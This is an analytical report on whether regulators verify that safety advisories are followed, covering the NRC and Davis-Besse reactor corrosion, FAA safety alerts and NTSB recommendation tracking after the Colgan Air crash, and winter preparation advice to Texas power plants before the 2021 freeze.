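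During the refuelling outage in spring 2000, a crew put a camera under the insulation. On the recording they talk of "mountains" and "piles" of deposits. A colleague estimated in a written report that 15 gallons of red and brown material had come out through the drainage holes. Workers washed the head with hot water for a day. Someone then removed the equipment without asking the engineer in charge, and workers reinstalled the head on schedule with deposits still covering its centre.

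Several accounts of this cleaning then circulated.

| Source | Account | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff newsletter, April 2000 | Workers had successfully cleaned the head | Not stated |
| Plant's quality assurance audit | Engineers had shown "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly | A written report on the deposits |
| Plant's presentation to an NRC commissioner, April 2001 | Workers had cleaned and inspected the head at past outages and found no leaks | Not stated |
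| Video recording, April 2000 | Large deposits remained near the centre | Camera under the insulation |

The quality assurance audit is the most instructive. The auditors worked in a separate part of the company, and their job was to check others' work, but they had not looked at the reactor head, watched the cleaning or seen the recording. Their audit repeated a colleague's paperwork as an independent finding, so anyone who later relied on it was relying on a self-report without knowing it.

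The NRC's senior resident inspector at the site also learned of the deposits when the outage began, but did not investigate them or inform his supervisor. He told the NRC task force that he had trusted the plant to deal with them because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably after the valve damage the year before.

The plant was also losing the people who might have recognised that the warning signs were related. Between 1991 and 2001 the engineering staff fell from 218 to 123, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after inflation. Eleven of the 21 engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in that work. The coordinator of the boric acid programme was also responsible for several other systems.

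At least one engineer at Davis-Besse still knew of the danger, however, and gave a talk at an industry workshop in May 2001 on what the plant had learned from the damaged valve. One lesson was that staff had failed to recognise red and brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" By then the reactor head was corroding under red deposits that the engineer's colleagues had filmed a year earlier.

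### The bulletin of 2001 and the discovery

The 1997 letter did prompt inspections at other plants, which led in spring 2001 to the discovery of long cracks running around several nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Such cracks are more dangerous than lengthwise ones because they can cut a nozzle off completely. In August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which recommended that the most vulnerable plants inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

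Davis-Besse belonged to this group. By the end of November, cracks had been found in every other reactor from its manufacturer. But the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to delay its inspection until the refuelling outage planned for spring 2002. NRC staff began drafting an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then sent more information, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February. FirstEnergy promised to examine every nozzle during the shutdown and to run the reactor head at a lower temperature until then.

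The NRC had asked pointed questions about past inspections and received still pictures of clean nozzles. The company told NRC staff that some deposits remained on the head, but did not say how large they were or that they were red. Nobody at the NRC asked to see the recordings. The task force believed that if staff had reviewed the same material in autumn 2001, they might have identified the leaks.

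Workers found the cavity almost by accident, when a cracked nozzle tipped sideways as they finished machining it for repair. More than six inches of surrounding steel should have held it in place. They examined the metal around it and found a hole with an area of 20 to 30 square inches. The task force dates the discovery to 5 March 2002, but the inspector general's auditors counted five days from 7 March to the NRC's first notice about it.

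The advisories did not simply fail, since at this last stage the reactor was open for inspection because of a bulletin. FirstEnergy agreed to a date several weeks earlier than it wanted because the agency was preparing an order. Fourteen years after the first letter on boric acid programmes, a specific request, a deadline and a credible threat of an order together led to an inspection in seven months.

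### The task force's case for verification

The NRC task force gave three reasons why nobody had prevented the damage. The NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience; the plant had not given safety problems proper attention; and the NRC had not put together what it already knew about Davis-Besse. The first reason led to the recommendations on generic communications.

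NRC guidance did not require anyone to assess whether plants had acted on bulletins, generic letters or information notices. Staff could write a special inspection instruction for a bulletin or generic letter, but they wrote none for the letters of 1988 and 1997. A separate NRC programme for "generic issues", problems that passed a threshold of risk, did require staff to verify plants' corrective actions and assess whether they worked. Nobody had ever proposed nozzle cracking or boric acid corrosion in general as a generic issue.

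Verification itself may have been part of the reason. Some NRC staff considered the generic issues programme too slow, since analysis alone could take a year or more and inspections came after that. The number of new issues fell to an average of 3.4 a year between 1992 and 2001. Staff with an urgent problem could issue a bulletin instead. An agency that requires verification for one kind of document but not for a quicker one should expect its staff to prefer the quicker one.

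The NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations* lists 51 proposals. The most relevant here is that the agency should require "short-term and long-term follow-on verification" of what plants do about bulletins and generic letters. Short-term verification would have shown whether Davis-Besse acted on the auditors' two suggestions of 1990, and long-term verification whether its staff still repaired every leaking joint in 1998. The task force set no interval for these checks and left the method to the agency.

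It also recommended safeguards against the specific ways checks had disappeared. The NRC should make sure that unrelated changes do not remove inspection procedures it wrote in response to a generic problem, and should reconsider the procedures it cancelled in 2001. The NRC should also verify the promises that owners' groups make on behalf of their members. Finally, it should review a sample of other important communications, especially those to which plants responded mainly by setting up a programme, since a programme can deteriorate while the document describing it stays the same.

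Even if all plants had verifiably followed the 1988 letter, they might not have been safe from serious corrosion. The task force noted tests in which acid from a leaking nozzle corroded steel at around 4 inches a year. At that rate, damage could become serious within one two-year operating cycle, even at a plant that did everything in the letter. This limitation hardly mattered at Davis-Besse, where deposits were visible at three outages in a row. For other plants, the NRC had to ask whether the advice was good enough as well as whether they followed it.

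### The audit of 2005 and what twelve plants can show

Three years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found in an audit that the agency still tracked its generic communications only until it issued them. The programme was small. In the 2004 financial year, the NRC's reactor office spent $43,000 and the time of about six full-time staff on it. Tracking every plant's response to every document would have needed more resources.

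The agency had based its claim that the programme worked on a review of two documents at 12 plants, three in each of its four regions. The commissioners had asked for an evaluation in March 2004, prompted by the Davis-Besse task force. Staff reported that plants had responded adequately to generic letters and bulletins, although the review covered no bulletins.

Even under generous assumptions, 12 plants cannot support such a broad conclusion. Suppose that staff had picked the plants at random, that every plant passed, and that the checks never missed a failure. If a share p of all plants has lapsed, each randomly chosen plant passes with probability 1 − p, and all 12 pass with probability

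(1 − p)^12

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with 12 passes at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

If 22 percent of plants had lapsed, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all 12 in the sample passed, and any lower rate would make a clean result more likely. The sample therefore could not rule out a lapse rate of 22 percent, though this is not evidence that the rate was that high.

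| Plants checked, all passing | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The formula assumes an unlimited number of plants. In an industry of exactly 100, the limit for a sample of 12 falls slightly, to 20 plants. Imperfect inspection raises the limit much more. If inspectors notice only half of the lapses they come across, the limit for 12 plants doubles to about 44 percent. The 1990 audit is a reason to take this seriously, because its sample of ten included Davis-Besse, which passed.

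The choice of documents limits the conclusion further. The agency wanted to know about its generic communications as a whole, but staff reviewed only two. If they had drawn two at random and found both effective, up to 78 percent of the others could still have been ineffective. They did not draw them at random, and the auditors found that people involved already believed the programme worked.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how common lapses are, but a poor way to find one dangerous plant. A random sample of 12 from the 73 reactors in the task force's data would have had about a 16 percent chance of including Davis-Besse. Inspectors looking for such a plant would do better to start with warning signs, such as filters that clog every day.

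The NRC replied in writing that its staff generally agreed with the findings and recommendations. Staff also gave ten detailed comments, nearly all about a separate finding on security advisories. The most substantial comment corrected a legal point. The draft audit had warned that the agency might be unable to "enforce" actions it requested or required, and staff objected that generic communications impose no enforceable requirements. The auditors changed the word to "pursue". In their comments, staff neither disputed that the NRC stopped tracking communications once it issued them nor defended the sample of two documents. The auditors recommended that the NRC track each communication from start to closure and develop a sound way to measure whether the programme works.

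### Later inspections and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The NRC did make later checks on boric acid corrosion routine, by adding plants' control programmes to the standard inspection around refuelling outages. This is full re-verification, but it covers only one hazard, and the NRC introduced it after that hazard had nearly caused an accident. The task force had asked for a wider process covering every significant bulletin and generic letter.

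In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that could also reduce inspections. The order is mainly about licensing new reactors faster, but it also directs the NRC to revise its oversight of operating reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens, and it allowed 18 months for final rules. Dropping inspections that find nothing of value need not weaken oversight, but the cancellations of 2001 show that a check can be dropped for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Anyone assessing the new rules could list the inspections that the NRC created in response to past events and see which remain.

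### INPO and evaluation by peers

Like the NRC, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) warned plants about boric acid. US utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to raise standards throughout the industry. It analyses events at member plants and sends the lessons to all of them. In the most serious cases, it includes specific recommendations that it expects every plant to carry out. Membership is legally voluntary, but every US utility that runs a reactor belongs.

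INPO also returns to plants repeatedly to check on its recommendations, which the NRC failed to do for its generic letters. About every two years, a team visits each plant to watch staff at work and review how the plant has handled earlier recommendations. The team includes experienced people from other utilities, who can recognize shortcuts from their own work. It reports to the utility's chief executive and gives the plant an overall rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare when they meet each year, so an executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues whose own companies would suffer if his plant had an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account.

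INPO keeps its evaluation reports confidential. The usual argument is that staff speak more freely to evaluators if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But the public therefore cannot tell whether a plant has carried out a given recommendation, or whether INPO's evaluators asked about it.

According to the NRC task force, INPO issued 18 documents between 1981 and 2002 that mostly dealt with boric acid corrosion. In 1993 it sent plants a detailed account of the cracked French nozzle, including the full inspection of the head and the leak detection system that followed. It asked operators to review their inspection programmes and find more ways to detect such cracks. Davis-Besse received this advice during the years when it dropped, and then repeatedly deferred, the openings that would have let its engineers see the whole head.

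Regular visits by experts and pressure on executives were not enough to make Davis-Besse act on shared lessons, which is evidence against the strong claim, sometimes made for peer review, that they are enough. The task force also mentions reviews of the plant by unnamed third parties, who noted the long history of leaks and the corroded valve but did not connect the two. If INPO's teams were among them, they made the same mistake as the NRC's inspectors. Pressure on a chief executive can only help with problems that the evaluators have recognised and reported.

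However, one plant is weak evidence of how well peer evaluation works in general. The NRC had full legal powers, inspectors permanently on site and 14 warnings of its own, and it missed the corrosion too, so the case gives no reason to prefer one system to the other. It also doesn't show how many plants cleaned and inspected their reactor heads because INPO told them to, since nobody investigates a head that never corroded. Proposals to copy INPO for AI developers have the same gap in their evidence. Filling it for Davis-Besse would require INPO's evaluation reports on the plant from the 1990s, which would show whether the teams ever asked to see the head.

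## Safety alerts to airlines and the public tracking of accident recommendations

The FAA has two main ways to warn airlines about a hazard. An airworthiness directive is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, for example by replacing a part or adding a procedure to the flight manual. A Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) only recommends action. The FAA does not routinely track whether airlines follow the recommendation, just as the NRC did not track what nuclear plants did about its letters.

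Directives also need follow-up, although inspectors can at least enforce them. In 2009 the FAA changed how it ensures that airlines comply with directives, on the advice of a joint FAA-industry review team (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009).

The FAA's Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs) began with *Introducing SAFOs* (2005), and the numbering in the agency's list, *All Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)*, reached seven for 2024. Compliance with some alerts is easy to check. In January 2011 the FAA recommended that operators measure tyre pressure often enough to keep it within the range in the maintenance manual, which an inspector could test with a gauge. Other alerts are vague. AIN's *FAA SAFO Warns Air Carriers of Visual Approach Risks* (2025) describes one that urged airlines to review safety information and examine their procedures, which an airline could claim to have done after one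 meeting.

The FAA and the industry have also disagreed about how voluntary the alerts are. The FAA's *Annual Report on Air Carrier Safety Recommendations* to Congress, current to 30 September 2011, says that such guidance is not mandatory but that the agency expects operators to evaluate it and adopt it "as necessary". AVweb's *NATA Airs Concern Over SAFOs* reports that a trade association had complained about similar wording because it feared that inspectors would treat an airline that declined a recommendation as breaking the rules.

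### The Colgan Air crash

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. It found that the captain had responded to a warning of an approaching stall by pulling back on the controls, when he should have pushed forward.

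NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA about the crash, discusses two alerts from 2006 on problems that investigators later found at Colgan. One covered fatigue and the ban on unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. The FAA recommended in the other that airlines identify pilots who repeatedly failed tests, review their whole record, and give them extra training and supervision. The captain had failed two flight tests at Colgan and several before he joined, but Colgan had no formal programme for such pilots. The Board found no evidence that the airline had started any of the actions in either alert. The FAA inspector responsible for Colgan's operations testified that he had not known about the remedial training alert.

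Following the alerts might not have prevented the crash. The Board did not list Colgan's inaction on them among the causes, and it thought the captain's reaction was consistent with startle and confusion. But extra training might have helped, since the captain had long-standing weaknesses in basic flying.

### How many airlines had followed one alert

In December 2007 the Board told the FAA it needed to survey every airline certified under the main airline rules, including regional airlines, about the remedial training alert. In April 2009, two months after the crash, the FAA ordered its inspectors to check, and it then published several results.

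| FAA statement | Airlines counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2009 | 82 certified under the main airline rules | 29 had taken the recommended actions (35%) |
| 30 October 2009 | 24 that also fly under commuter and charter rules | 2 had taken them (8%) |
| 10 December 2009 | Those without an advanced qualification programme | Two-thirds had systems for managing such pilots |
| 27 January 2010 | 85 without an advanced qualification programme | 62 had full programmes between June and September 2009 (73%) |
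| 27 January 2010 | All | All now had programmes |

The FAA's figures for 2009 range from about a third of airlines to nearly three-quarters. Part of the difference may arise because the later counts left out airlines with an advanced qualification programme, a voluntary alternative to the standard training rules. The FAA may also have judged compliance less strictly in the later counts. The January figures also contain an arithmetical error, since 62 airlines with full programmes, 15 with partial ones and nine with none make 86, not 85. The Board did not treat the final claim as settling the matter, because it had not determined how well the new programmes dealt with pilots' failures.

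None of these figures measures the alert's influence. The FAA had acknowledged in 2006 that many airlines already ran remedial training, so the alert probably had no effect on some of the 29 or 62. The last 24 airlines reportedly adopted programmes within months of the inspectors' visits. Being asked may have prompted them, but the crash and the congressional hearings that followed may have done so too.

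### The recommendation to document responses

The Board accepted that SAFOs might suit routine information or a first quick warning. It objected to using them for critical information that requires airlines to change their practices, because nothing obliges the FAA to measure the result. When the FAA cited its inspectors' workload, the Board answered that finding out whether airlines need to act, and whether they have, is an inherent part of an inspector's job.

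In February 2010, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued recommendation A-10-31, which asked the FAA to document that all airlines, charter operators and shared-ownership companies had taken "appropriate action" on safety-critical information. The FAA could do this by adding follow-up to its Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) process. The FAA was also considering an "operational directive", which would work like an airworthiness directive but apply to procedures. Operators would have to comply with it, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

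On 30 September 2011 the FAA listed A-10-31 as "actions in progress". The Board's later classifications, including whether the recommendation is still open, are in its public database under that number. After two later crashes, the Board repeated five of the 25 recommendations from its 2010 letter, but not A-10-31. SAFOs are still voluntary. *CONGRATULATIONS FAA team*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, quotes a 2026 alert: "Conformity with the guidance is voluntary only." The FAA may still have carried out A-10-31, since it could record what airlines do about advice without making the advice compulsory.

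The FAA has followed up some individual alerts. In January 2011 it told inspectors to check whether airlines had added an August 2008 alert to their training for DC-9, MD-80 and MD-90 jets. In March 2011 it told them to verify airlines' written policies on what pilots call out when they abandon a landing, the subject of a March 2010 alert. The Board wanted checks like these, but the FAA chose which alerts to follow up case by case, and a single check of each does not show whether airlines kept up the practice.

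### How the Board tracks its recommendations

The Board keeps much better records of its own recommendations than the FAA keeps of its alerts. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to reply to each recommendation addressed to him, though he may refuse all or part of it. Since 2010 the department has also had to report to Congress each year on recommendations about airlines that are unfinished or refused. The report must give the department's plans and proposed completion date for each unfinished recommendation, explain any missed deadline, and state the reasons for each refusal.

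The Board then assigns a label from the list in NTSB's *Status Explanation*. The main ones are below.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | The Board has issued the recommendation and has no reply yet |
| Open, Response Received | Board members have not yet approved the staff's assessment of the reply |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The planned action would comply |
| Open, Acceptable Alternate Response | A different plan would meet the objective |
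| Open, Unacceptable Response | The addressee disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The addressee reports completed action that complies |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The addressee reports a different action that meets the objective |
| Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action | The addressee reports more than the Board had envisioned |
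| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The addressee disagrees and more letters would be pointless, or it missed the time goals |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The Board accepts the reasons for refusal, or the addressee already complied |

A separate label covers addressees that never reply. According to the NTSB, only a Board vote can close a recommendation. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions* explains that the public can search all the recommendations, more than 13,000 since 1967, in a database called CAROL. A passenger can therefore find out that the FAA rejected a particular recommendation, but has no comparable way to learn whether an airline ignored a SAFO.

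The Board also publishes a Most Wanted List of its priorities. It used to attach individual recommendations and their labels to the list, but now it names only broader issues. It chooses these partly by whether "the climate is ripe for change", so progress on the list is a poor guide to progress on recommendations in general.

### Acceptance rates and times to closure

In a fact sheet that Pimentel quotes, the FAA said that it and the Board "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time". The figure is hard to use without the number of recommendations or the years covered. It also covers only agreement on a course of action, which comes before completing it.

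The FAA's first yearly report to Congress is more precise. It covered 257 recommendations about airlines.

| FAA's position, 30 September 2011 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted, or planned to | 121 | 47% |
| Partially adopted, or planned to | 88 | 34% |
| Not adopted | 27 | 11% |
| Undecided | 21 | 8% |

The report left out recommendations that the Board had already closed as acceptable, so these shares are not a long-run acceptance rate. They also combine plans with results, since the FAA was still working on 164 of the 257 and considered the other 93 finished. The Board had disagreed on 33 of those 93 and asked the FAA to reconsider, but the FAA again concluded that it was done.

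ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (2019) gives some evidence of how long recommendations take to close. It lists eight closures from the Most Wanted List, across all kinds of transport. The Board rated the action acceptable or better in six cases and unacceptable in one, and replaced the eighth recommendation with a newer one. Based on the year of issue in each recommendation's number, the approximate ages at closure were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 10, 10 and 15 years, with a median of five and a half. Eight priority items are a small and unusual sample. Counting only closed recommendations also makes the process seem faster than it is, because the slowest cases are still open.

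### Sixteen years on pilots' working hours

A recommendation can stay open for years while the rule it calls for remains unfinished, as happened with A-95-113. In 1995 the Board asked the FAA to finish reviewing its limits on pilots' flying and duty hours and to revise them within a year, taking account of research on fatigue. The FAA proposed a rule that December, but ran into technical and operational problems and referred the matter to an advisory committee, which could not reach a consensus. The FAA never finished the rule and withdrew the proposal in November 2009, nine months after the Colgan crash.

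By then the FAA had set up a new committee, which submitted recommendations in less than seven weeks. The agency proposed another rule in September 2010 and planned to finish it by 30 November 2011. In its report to Congress, the FAA listed A-95-113 among the recommendations it would "fully adopt", whereas the Board had labelled the FAA's response unacceptable in December 2009. Both descriptions were reasonable, since the FAA was describing its intention and the Board was objecting to 14 years of delay. The tracking had kept the delay on the public record, but the timing suggests that the crash did more than the label to prompt the FAA to act on the rule.

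The Board can label a response unacceptable even when much has changed. In 1996 it asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers test aircraft for all the icing conditions the aircraft may fly in. The FAA issued more than 40 airworthiness directives and two sets of new certification requirements, but in April 2010 the Board still considered the response unacceptable because important parts of it were unfinished.

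### What a closed recommendation proves

The Board's definitions of successful closure all refer to what the recipient's response "indicates". The Board may know more about a particular case, but a recommendation can be labelled successfully closed without anyone inspecting an airline. In its Colgan investigation, the Board came across three subjects on which it had closed earlier recommendations.

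| Earlier recommendation | FAA action | Closeout | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train pilots to monitor instruments and challenge errors (1994) | Revised an advisory circular | Acceptable alternate action, 1996 | Colgan had no specific training that emphasised monitoring |
| Watch fast-growing airlines more closely (1996) | Developed risk indicators for targeting inspections | Acceptable action, 2004 | Colgan grew by about 30 percent, with no sign of extra inspections |
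| Strongly encourage regional airlines to analyse flight data (2007) | Spoke at conferences and issued guidance | Acceptable action, 2008 | Three regional airlines had programmes running or planned in July 2009 |

In the last case, the Board had asked the FAA only to encourage airlines, and the FAA did so, so closure could be correct even if no airline responded. The Board's label was more misleading for the 1996 recommendation, because the FAA had created a tool but inspectors did not use it effectively. A Transportation Department audit had found the same problem at five growing airlines in June 2005, seven months after the closeout.

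Recommendations to private bodies can end in the same way. NAAA's *NTSB Closes Special Investigative Report on Agricultural Aviation Industry* reports that the Board closed three recommendations on crop-spraying flights as acceptable after the trade association produced educational material and the FAA issued a SAFO. The Board gave the association its highest label for a fourth recommendation, from 2014. Homendy (2025), the Board's chair, cited training material on the association's website and the association's help with guidelines for testing pilots. This shows that the association acted, but it would take a survey or observation of pilots to show that they fly more safely.

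The Board sometimes asks for stronger evidence before closing a recommendation. In 2005 it recommended that the FAA require airlines to obtain records of the flight tests that job applicants had failed. The FAA instead advised airlines that they could request the records with the applicant's consent. The Board provisionally accepted this approach in 2006, but wanted a survey of how many airlines were doing it. The FAA had not conducted one by the Colgan hearing in 2009, when the responsible FAA official said that only one or two airlines had contacted him for such information. In 2010 the Board changed the recommendation's label to unacceptable, citing the FAA's failure to show that airlines were complying voluntarily.

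### The case for leaving alerts voluntary

The FAA's best argument for alerts is speed, as the rule on pilots' hours illustrates. The agency issued its tyre-pressure alert within about a year of the Board's recommendation. The Board still asks for SAFOs when it wants to spread advice. In its letter of July 2024, the NTSB (2024) continued to press for one on air tour companies' use of flight data. The FAA considered it unnecessary because it already discussed the subject in operators' training.

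Lawmakers responded to the Colgan findings by proposing to make the Board's recommendations mandatory, as AVweb's *Colgan Air, FAA, Lawmakers Respond To NTSB Findings* reported. The FAA could then no longer reject a recommendation that costs more than it is worth. Someone else has to weigh the costs and benefits of the Board's recommendations, because the Board does not formally study them.

Differences between airlines are another reason for leaving advice voluntary. After the crash the Board wanted every airline to analyse its recorded flight data routinely. The FAA replied that there were several ways to collect such information and that each airline should choose one suited to its size and operations. It added that virtually all major passenger airlines already had programmes, and that a mandate could weaken them because the law kept the data confidential only if airlines shared it voluntarily.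 The Board took the confidentiality concern seriously enough to recommend new legal protection for the data.

The argument from high voluntary adoption is weaker. NTSB's *FOQA Programs, FAA Oversight, and SAFO Process* reports that in January 2010, 35 of 100 airlines had FOQA programmes and those 35 had 94 percent of the aircraft, so most of the airlines without one were small. The two other US airlines that flew Colgan's type of turboprop had no programme, so Colgan could not have learned from their data how often pilots received stall warnings.

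The need for speed and the differences between airlines are good reasons not to make every alert binding, but the FAA could still ask airlines what they did. It could send an alert immediately, collect answers a year later, and accept "not applicable" with a reason. Workload is a more relevant objection. With seven alerts a year and the 106 airlines in the FAA's October 2009 count, inspectors would have to collect up to 742 answers annually, not counting those from charter operators. The Board had asked for documentation only on safety-critical information, which would reduce that number.

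## Winter preparation advice to US power plants, 2011 to 2026

In early February 2011, during a severe cold spell, 210 generating units in Texas broke down, lost output or failed to start. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, ordered rolling blackouts that affected 3.2 million customers. Without that order, the whole grid would very likely have suffered uncontrolled blackouts.

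The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves binding reliability standards for the grid, investigated the outages with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standards. Their staff's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) attributed 67 percent of the generator failures, measured by lost energy, directly to the weather. Plant owners had received accurate forecasts and reported having winter procedures. The investigators suspected that the procedures were inadequate or that plant staff had not followed them properly.

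After a freeze in 1989 comparable to the one in 2011, the Public Utility Commission of Texas recommended that power plants prepare better for winter. The recommendations were voluntary, and over time plants stopped following them. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

### The 2011 recommendations

Many southern power plants stand in the open air so that heat does not build up in summer, which leaves pipes and instruments exposed in a freeze. Sensing lines, the narrow tubes that connect instruments to the equipment they measure, are a common weak point. If the water in one freezes, the instrument can give a false reading and the unit may shut down. Plants protect such parts with insulation, wind breaks and heat tracing, usually electric cables that warm the pipes.

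FERC and NERC staff made 26 recommendations about electricity in 2011. The table lists some that *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021) later singled out as advice that could have helped prevent the next disaster.

| Recommendation of 2011 | Status for plants before February 2021 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain heat tracing and insulation, and put up wind breaks | Voluntary | Texas rule from December 2021; national standard on inspection and maintenance from April 2023 |
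| Train staff for winter every year | Voluntary | Texas rule requires winter training |
| Establish what temperature each unit can withstand | Voluntary | Texas rule and national standard |
| Consider designing new plants for the lowest temperature recorded nearby | Voluntary | FERC and NERC staff proposed a binding standard in 2021 |
| Identify gas facilities that need power during blackouts | Most gas facilities surveyed had no protection | FERC and NERC staff proposed a binding standard in 2021 |

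NERC also had a voluntary guideline on winter readiness, which advised owners to identify the components most likely to shut a unit down. Texas made some of the paperwork compulsory. Allgower (2014) explained to plant owners in *Texas RE and ERCOT Workshop for Generator Weatherization* that each company had to declare between 1 November and 1 December that it had completed, or would complete, the critical work in its own winter plan. A company could therefore comply by carrying out a weak plan, or by sending ERCOT a schedule for unfinished work.

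### Site visits from 2011 to 2021

ERCOT began visiting plants in the winter of 2011–12, usually with Texas RE, the regional body that works under NERC. They typically visited 75 to 80 generating units a year until the winter of 2019–20. ERCOT monitored more than 700 units by 2021, so a year's visits covered roughly a tenth of them. They tried to see the larger coal and gas plants at least once every three years, and gave priority to those that had frozen before or had earlier recommendations to carry out.

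On these visits, the teams verified each plant's preparations by comparing its winter plan with what staff had done, reading maintenance records, and examining parts that had frozen the previous winter. If they found deficiencies, they scheduled another visit before the next winter, but they could only recommend improvements. ERCOT and Texas RE staff also found it hard to judge whether a plan was adequate unless the unit had already frozen, partly because no common standard specified the temperature a plant had to withstand.

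The best records are from the winter of 2013–14, when ERCOT selected 53 sites to visit. Forty percent of the plants visited did no annual training for extreme cold. Staff at some plants could not say without further research what temperature their units could withstand. Plants that tested their heat tracing every year reported that 10 to 15 percent of it had failed.

At that failure rate, a plant can lose much of its protection without anyone deciding to abandon it. If heat tracing fails at a constant rate and nobody tests or repairs it in the three years between visits, 73 percent still works at the lower failure rate (0.90³) and 61 percent at the higher one (0.85³). A plant that passed one visit could therefore have lost more than a quarter of its heat tracing by the next, so its own yearly tests mattered at least as much as the visits.

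The programme's first serious test came on 6 January 2014, when so many units were unavailable that ERCOT entered emergency operations (ERCOT, *Final Report*, 2014). Within days, ERCOT staff visited five plants that had frozen.

| Plant | What visitors found |
|---|---|
| A | Heat tracing had failed and the unit shut down |
| B | A faulty switch had left a third of the heat tracing for critical equipment without power |
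| C | Many of the same parts froze as in February 2011 |
| D | Critical instruments stood unprotected from the wind |
| E | An instrument froze that had never frozen before |

Plants A and B had installed the recommended protection, but it did not work on the day. Plant C is the clearest case of a plant that had not fixed a known problem. ERCOT could not order repairs, so it contacted the company's executives.

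The state commission had little more power over the plants. Its chair, DeAnn Walker, said after the 2021 disaster that it could enforce the rules on emergency plans but could not require plants to prepare their equipment for winter. According to NBC 5, a Dallas television station, she also said that the commission did not know whether ERCOT's visits were finding deficiencies. ERCOT only had to tell the commission which companies had failed to submit a plan. In each of the two winters before the disaster, 42 companies missed the deadline. NBC 5's *Many Power Plants Did Not Meet Winter Recommendations in Past Seasons* reported that many of the plants ERCOT visited had not met all of its recommendations.

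The number of visits stayed fairly steady for nine winters. Because of the pandemic, ERCOT and Texas RE did the 2020–21 checks remotely, so neither inspected plants in person in the months before the worst freeze.

### The freeze of February 2021

In Texas and neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units broke down, reduced output or failed to start a total of 4,124 times between 8 and 20 February 2021. Early on 15 February, Texas came within minutes of a complete blackout. The grid's frequency stayed for more than four minutes at a level so low that many generators disconnect automatically after nine. ERCOT prevented the collapse by cutting power to customers. Its blackouts lasted almost three days, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power.

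FERC and NERC staff reported at least 210 deaths, using a count from July 2021. Most were connected to the power cuts, with causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The Texas health department later put the state's official toll at 246.

| Cause | Share of generating unit failures |
|---|---|
| Freezing | 44.2% |
| Fuel problems | 31.4% |
| Mechanical or electrical faults | 21% |

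Of the failures from freezing, 81 percent happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. If that percentage uses the same count as the share of all failures caused by freezing, about 36 percent of all failures came from units that froze in conditions they should have withstood. But some of the stated limits were probably unreliable, because many owners did not know their plant's design temperature, and the limits might not account for wind, which cools exposed equipment faster.

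### How much of the loss better preparation could have prevented

The 2021 blackouts were partly the fault of plants that had ignored precautions FERC and NERC staff recommended ten years earlier. The parts that froze were often the same kinds that had frozen in 2011, and the investigators considered the freezing outages preventable.

Most of the units that failed had some kind of winter plan. In the affected area, 78 units had none, 26 of them in ERCOT's territory. Even if all 78 had failed, they would make up only about 7 percent of the 1,045 units that did. Before that winter, 147 of 153 companies surveyed in ERCOT's territory had filed the yearly declaration. But companies were reporting on work they had set for themselves, so the declarations were little evidence of whether a unit would run at 10°F. Only 27 percent of the owners and operators in ERCOT's territory had changed their plans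 in the previous three years.

Fuel supply is a stronger objection to blaming the plants. Gas production in Texas fell by as much as 70 percent, and gas shortages caused 27.3 percent of all generating unit failures. Even a perfectly insulated gas plant stops if its pipeline runs short. The blackouts in turn worsened the shortages by cutting power to gas wells and processing facilities that supplied the plants. The 2011 report had advised the companies that run the power lines to review which gas facilities needed electricity. Some of the fuel losses might therefore have been avoidable too, but not through better preparation at power plants.

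Some evidence suggests that the advice worked for plants that followed it. Allgower reported that plants with detailed winter plans and checklists had stayed online with only minor problems in February 2011. The generating capacity that ERCOT lost to frozen instruments during cold spells had also fallen before 2021. Neither observation is conclusive, because careful owners may also have newer equipment, and the cold spells between 2011 and 2021 were milder than the one that followed. A better test would compare the failure rates of plants that had and had not carried out all the recommendations, using units of similar type and age that experienced the same temperatures. FERC and NERC staff did not publish such a comparison, so it is impossible to say how many of the 1,045 units would have kept running if they had followed the advice.

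### Binding rules and the first inspections

In June 2021, months after the Uri freeze, the governor of Texas signed a law requiring the state commission to write winter standards, and plants had to meet the first of them by 1 December. Power Magazine's *ERCOT Confident Generators Deficient During Uri Freeze Debacle Ready for Winter* reports that, according to the commission, the rule made established industry practices mandatory, backed by inspections and much larger fines. Consultants had drawn up some of these standards more than ten years earlier. Companies had to submit a detailed report with photographs and a notarised statement, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

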